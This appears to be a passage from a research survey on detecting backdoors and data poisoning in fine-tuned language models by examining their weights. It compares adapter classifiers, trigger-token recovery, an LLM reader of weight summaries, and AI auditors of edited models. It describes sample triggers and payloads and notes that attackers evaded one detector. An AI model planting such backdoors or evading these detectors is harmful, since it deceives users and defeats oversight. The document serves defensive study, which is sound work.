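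The weights can also help narrow down the dataset. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use the difference between a fine-tune and its base model to pick public documents that would produce a similar change. A model trained on their selection sorted news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen data and 88% for an expert benchmark. The selected documents are a workable substitute for the training data, but need not include any of the original examples. *WARP* (2026) estimates how much of the data came from each of several known subjects. Its average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for a small GPT-2, which is too large to reveal poison that makes up 1% of the data.

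### Why known parents do not reveal unknown poison

The tests of parentage and training order that give exact p-values compare the suspect model with a random outcome that the tester has on record, either the arrangement of a model's hidden units or the order of its shuffled training data. An unrelated model is extremely unlikely to match that record. An inspector looking for poison has no such record, because only the attacker knows what the poisoned examples contained.

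Suppose a second model is fine-tuned from the same base model as the code assistant, on the same coding examples but without the 200 poisoned requests. The independence test would correctly find that both models are related to the base model. The query test would probably identify the same parent for both, and the family tree would show them as siblings. The base model's training order would leave the same kind of trace in both, and could not reveal anything about the fine-tuning data. Comparing activations might show that both had learned to write code.

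The inspector would then know a good deal about where the assistant came from but have no reason to prefer its twin. Petrowitsch and colleagues adapt comparisons with the base model to search for backdoors. If one of the inspector's comparisons produced "harbour release", that would be a real lead. But an honest developer might have trained the assistant on files from a project called Harbour, so the inspector would still have to try the phrase and read the login pages.

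## Reading a fine-tune's weights for a backdoor, 2025 to 2026

The code assistant and its honest twin answer ordinary requests the same way, but the phrase "for the harbour release" affects them differently, so their weights must differ somewhere. An inspector who has the assistant and its base model can subtract the base model's weights from the assistant's and look for traces of the poison in this weight difference.

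Subtracting the base model's weights helps because fine-tuning changes them so little. In Khilar's experiments, an ordinary fine-tune made a change only 0.06% to 0.11% as large as the original weights. If a weight goes from 0.8000 to 0.8006, nearly all of the new value comes from the base model, while the difference of 0.0006 comes entirely from fine-tuning. The same subtraction had already helped Huster and colleagues' linear classifier in the TrojAI programme.

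Most of the difference still comes from the model learning its ordinary task, so the inspector needs a way to recognise the part that comes from a backdoor.

### Classifiers for LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter file contains the weight difference itself, so no subtraction is needed. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector, trained a classifier directly on adapter weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) first reduces each adapter to 20 statistics.

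They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a reply, so it might dominate an adapter's change. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If the strengths are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the share of the strongest direction is:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a share of 0.4, while strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.7. The other four statistics are the largest strength, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strengths are spread, and the kurtosis of the individual numbers. The team computed all five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer and trained a linear classifier on the results.

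For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the classifier learned from 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, then correctly classified all 100 new adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. Each base model needed its own classifier because the most informative statistic differed from one model to the next.

In some Llama adapters, the strongest direction also revealed the payload. The team listed the 20 tokens that this direction favoured most. At 5% poison, a piece of the attacker's word "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average, and at 3% about tenth. At 1% it was usually missing from the list.

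The perfect scores depend on a close match between the training and test adapters. The poisoned adapters in both sets used the same poisoning rates and the same two kinds of trigger, the odd token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The attacker also knew nothing about the detector. 150 clean adapters are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1%, since a detector with that rate would flag none of them about 22% of the time.

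### A signal that fades in larger models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such statistics will work on larger models. Lelle's adapters turned versions of Qwen 2.5 into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The backdoor made the filter label an injection harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

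Lelle measured the size of the change in each of an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The adjusted sizes varied more in poisoned adapters. The standard deviation separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the model with 1.5 billion weights, but 0.65 on the version with 7 billion. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried on the larger model had a ROC-AUC above 0.70.

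The cause was the random seed. Poison raised the statistic by about 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores in the smaller model, but by only 0.26 standard deviations in the larger one, where changing the seed therefore mattered more than adding poison. Lelle had only four clean adapters for each model size, so both ROC-AUC values are rough, but the overlap in the larger model was extensive, with 11 of its 19 poisoned adapters scoring below the highest clean one.

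The larger model was also easier to poison. Fifteen poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% in the smaller model.

Thresholds did not carry over between adapters of different ranks either. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. The adapter's settings file lists its rank, so an inspector can correct for this, but would need reference adapters of each rank.

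A test that runs the model worked better. It puts various phrases in front of prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers unusually often. With the threshold from the smaller model, it flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tried on the larger model and passed the only clean adapter. But it works best when one of the phrases resembles the trigger. The backdoored filters reacted to any RFC number but mostly ignored references to ISO standards, so an inspector could not cover all citations with a few examples.

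### Harmful training without a trigger

Fine-tuning that makes a model more harmful in general may leave a clearer trace. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes TRACE, which scores a fine-tune by comparing its weight difference with those of harmful and harmless reference fine-tunes.

In one test, each model trained on 10,000 examples. The clean model's data came from 13 sources of ordinary instructions. For the other models, the researchers replaced some of this data with examples of a model obeying harmful requests. The TRACE score rose with the share of harmful examples. It also predicted how easily attacks could make the finished model obey harmful requests, with a correlation of about 0.89 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen. The references came from much smaller training runs, and the researchers did not adjust them for this test.

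This is close to a history feature, because the score depends on what was in the training data and changes little when the rest of the data varies in size and variety. But an inspector could also discover the tendency by trying the attacks, which isn't possible for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. TRACE did much worse on trigger backdoors. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that TRACE needed backdoored reference fine-tunes and even then reached an average ROC-AUC of only 0.72.

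### Finding the trigger in the weights

All these methods give a score, which an inspector cannot check by typing something into the model. Khilar's method gives a word. It assumes that a model trained to react to a trigger must have changed the weights that process the trigger's tokens, and that it changed them more for those tokens than for others. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted clean fine-tune of the same base model from those of the suspect. The base model cancels out.
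2. Find the activations that each token in the vocabulary produces at a given layer. To do this, run the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and average the results. The suspect itself never runs.
3. Multiply each token's activations by the weight difference, and measure the length of the result. A long result means that the suspect processes this token differently.
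4. Make the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tunes, to learn what is normal for each token.
5. Repeat this for several early layers, keep each token's highest standardised score, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

If ΔW is the weight difference in one matrix and x(k) stands for the activations of token k, the raw score from step 3 is:

σ(k) = average over the matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

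Step 4 turns it into a standard score, where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of the raw score among the clean pairs:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method fails without step 4, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of a given base model. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. For example, "the" might normally score 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and "ledger" 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a suspect gives 55 for "the" and 6 for "ledger", "the" has a much higher raw score, but its standard score is only 1, compared with 8 for "ledger".

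One of Khilar's test models answered questions about capital cities. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, the model still answered Lima, but if the question began with "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with the user. The training data contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with correct answers, so that a method could not succeed just by noticing an unusual opening. The method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

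It identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2, which has 360 million weights, and six in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before making these models. An inspector who knows one token can try likely completions of the trigger. In six earlier test models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without making ordinary answers less accurate.

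The method needs no poisoned fine-tunes and only about six clean ones, which can be for a different task. That is far fewer than the 4,096 reference models Xu and colleagues trained in 2019. A company could train that many to check the code assistant, where "harbour" or "release" would be a useful result.

The trace is apparently a record of the training more than a part of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. So even when the method correctly identifies a trigger, the backdoor may no longer work.

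Training settings can also make the method give wrong results. Khilar used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, and this test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to a normal size removed these false alarms and still caught every backdoor in that test.

An attacker who knew the statistic defeated it by training eight models so that the statistic stayed low. Their backdoors still worked every time, and their ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

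Khilar's main test models had at most about 500 million weights, and each trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Lelle's results suggest the trace could be much fainter in a larger model. A trigger such as a writing style also can't be found by looking for a single word.

### A language model as the reader

Khilar looks for the trigger on the input side of the weights, while Bulut looks on the output side, where the payload may appear. A script converts the weight difference into one page of text, which a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then interprets.

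The test models were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, and wrote code that sends requests to websites. When the trigger was present, a backdoored model changed the end of the address from ".test" to ".invalid". Half of the page lists tokens that line up with the main directions of the weight change. The other half covers 115 tokens from typical answers. The script passes each of these tokens through one part of the last layer, first with the base model's weights and then with the fine-tune's, and lists the tokens that score higher with the fine-tune's.

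On the page for one backdoored model, one row shows that the fine-tune favours "invalid" where the model is about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes does this. Most of the other 79 rows are noise.

The reader also receives a brief, a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Most detectors don't have this information. For example, a company might want its code to use new addresses, and the weights can't show whether a new address is part of an attack or belongs to a service the company paid for. The reader flags a fine-tune if it estimates a more than 50% chance of a security-relevant change that the brief doesn't cover.

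| Hidden change | Fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| Address changed to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Address changed to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Address changed to a look-alike | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| None | 7 of 320 |

The reader also described the change correctly in all 40 cases in the first row. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines of the page that showed the change, and one when the brief allowed the change. With 320 clean models, far more than in most tests of this kind, the actual false positive rate is probably below about 4%.

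The rest of the table shows that the page works mainly on changes that replace one word with another. Bulut designed it while looking at models that replaced ".test" with ".invalid". The code assistant's master password adds code to a login page, so it resembles the extra request, which the reader missed more than half the time. The reader also did worse with less poison, flagging 15 of 16 models with 22% poison but 11 of 16 with 4%.

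The page accounts for most of the language model's success. A simple script that looked for new words in addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it wrongly flagged 26 clean models, compared with the language model's seven. A small trained classifier also flagged 40 when Bulut set its threshold to give no more false alarms than the language model. In an earlier pilot, a language model received the weights themselves and tools to analyse them. It picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when shown each one alongside its clean counterpart, but flagged only two of the 17 when it saw one model at a time.

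Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut had the base model and the fine-tune each process six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely. The same language model read this list and flagged 46 of the 47, though the difference from the 40 flagged by reading weights could be chance. The six tasks did not contain the trigger, and the backdoored models hardly ever wrote the wrong address without it, but training had still made "invalid" a little more likely where "test" belonged.

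The gap was too large for that on LoRA adapters, where the reader flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters by comparing outputs and none from their weights. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the page that examines another part of the last layer was empty. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues showed that attention matrices can carry a trace of a backdoor, but this page does not make it visible.

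Bulut repeated a small part of the experiment on a model with 1 billion weights, and the reader flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. Neither the page nor the comparison of outputs has been tested against an attacker who knows about it.

### Audits without a base model

Liu, Xu and colleagues found in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) that AI systems can now plant backdoors by editing a model's weights directly. A model can therefore have a backdoor even if its training was clean, and a truthful record of that training rules out such a backdoor only if a hash ties the record to the exact weights the user received.

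Zeng and colleagues, whose paper Bulut cites, tested whether language models could recognise edited models. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each examined 114 models with a few edited neurons and 103 unedited public models, one at a time, with up to two hours for each. Both could read the weights of the model under test and run it, but they had no base model. Subtracting a base model's weights would have made a small edit much easier to find. They had to judge each model tampered or clean, or leave the question open.

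| Auditor | Models examined | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (2%) | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra caught more edited models, but it never classified a model as clean. Its false positive rate was only 1% because it gave no decision on 102 of the 103 unedited models. It wrongly flagged the other one as edited. A company using it would deploy 31 of the 114 edited models if it accepted every undecided model, or reject all 217 models if it rejected every undecided one.

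The missing decisions matter much less for Claude Opus 5.5. Counting them as alarms would raise its false positive rate from 2% to 7%. It correctly cleared 96 unedited models but also cleared 47 edited ones, so its verdict that a model is clean is weak evidence.

The 114 edited models were also variants of only three base models, all edited by one method. The same is true of the edited models used to test Zeng and colleagues' own detector. That detector's false positive rate of 9.7% comes from three false alarms among 31 unedited models, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

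The scanner described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) has the same difficulty clearing models. It labelled four of five backdoored models and no clean ones "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". A user could act on a "backdoored" label, but a "suspicious" label would not help them decide whether to deploy a model.
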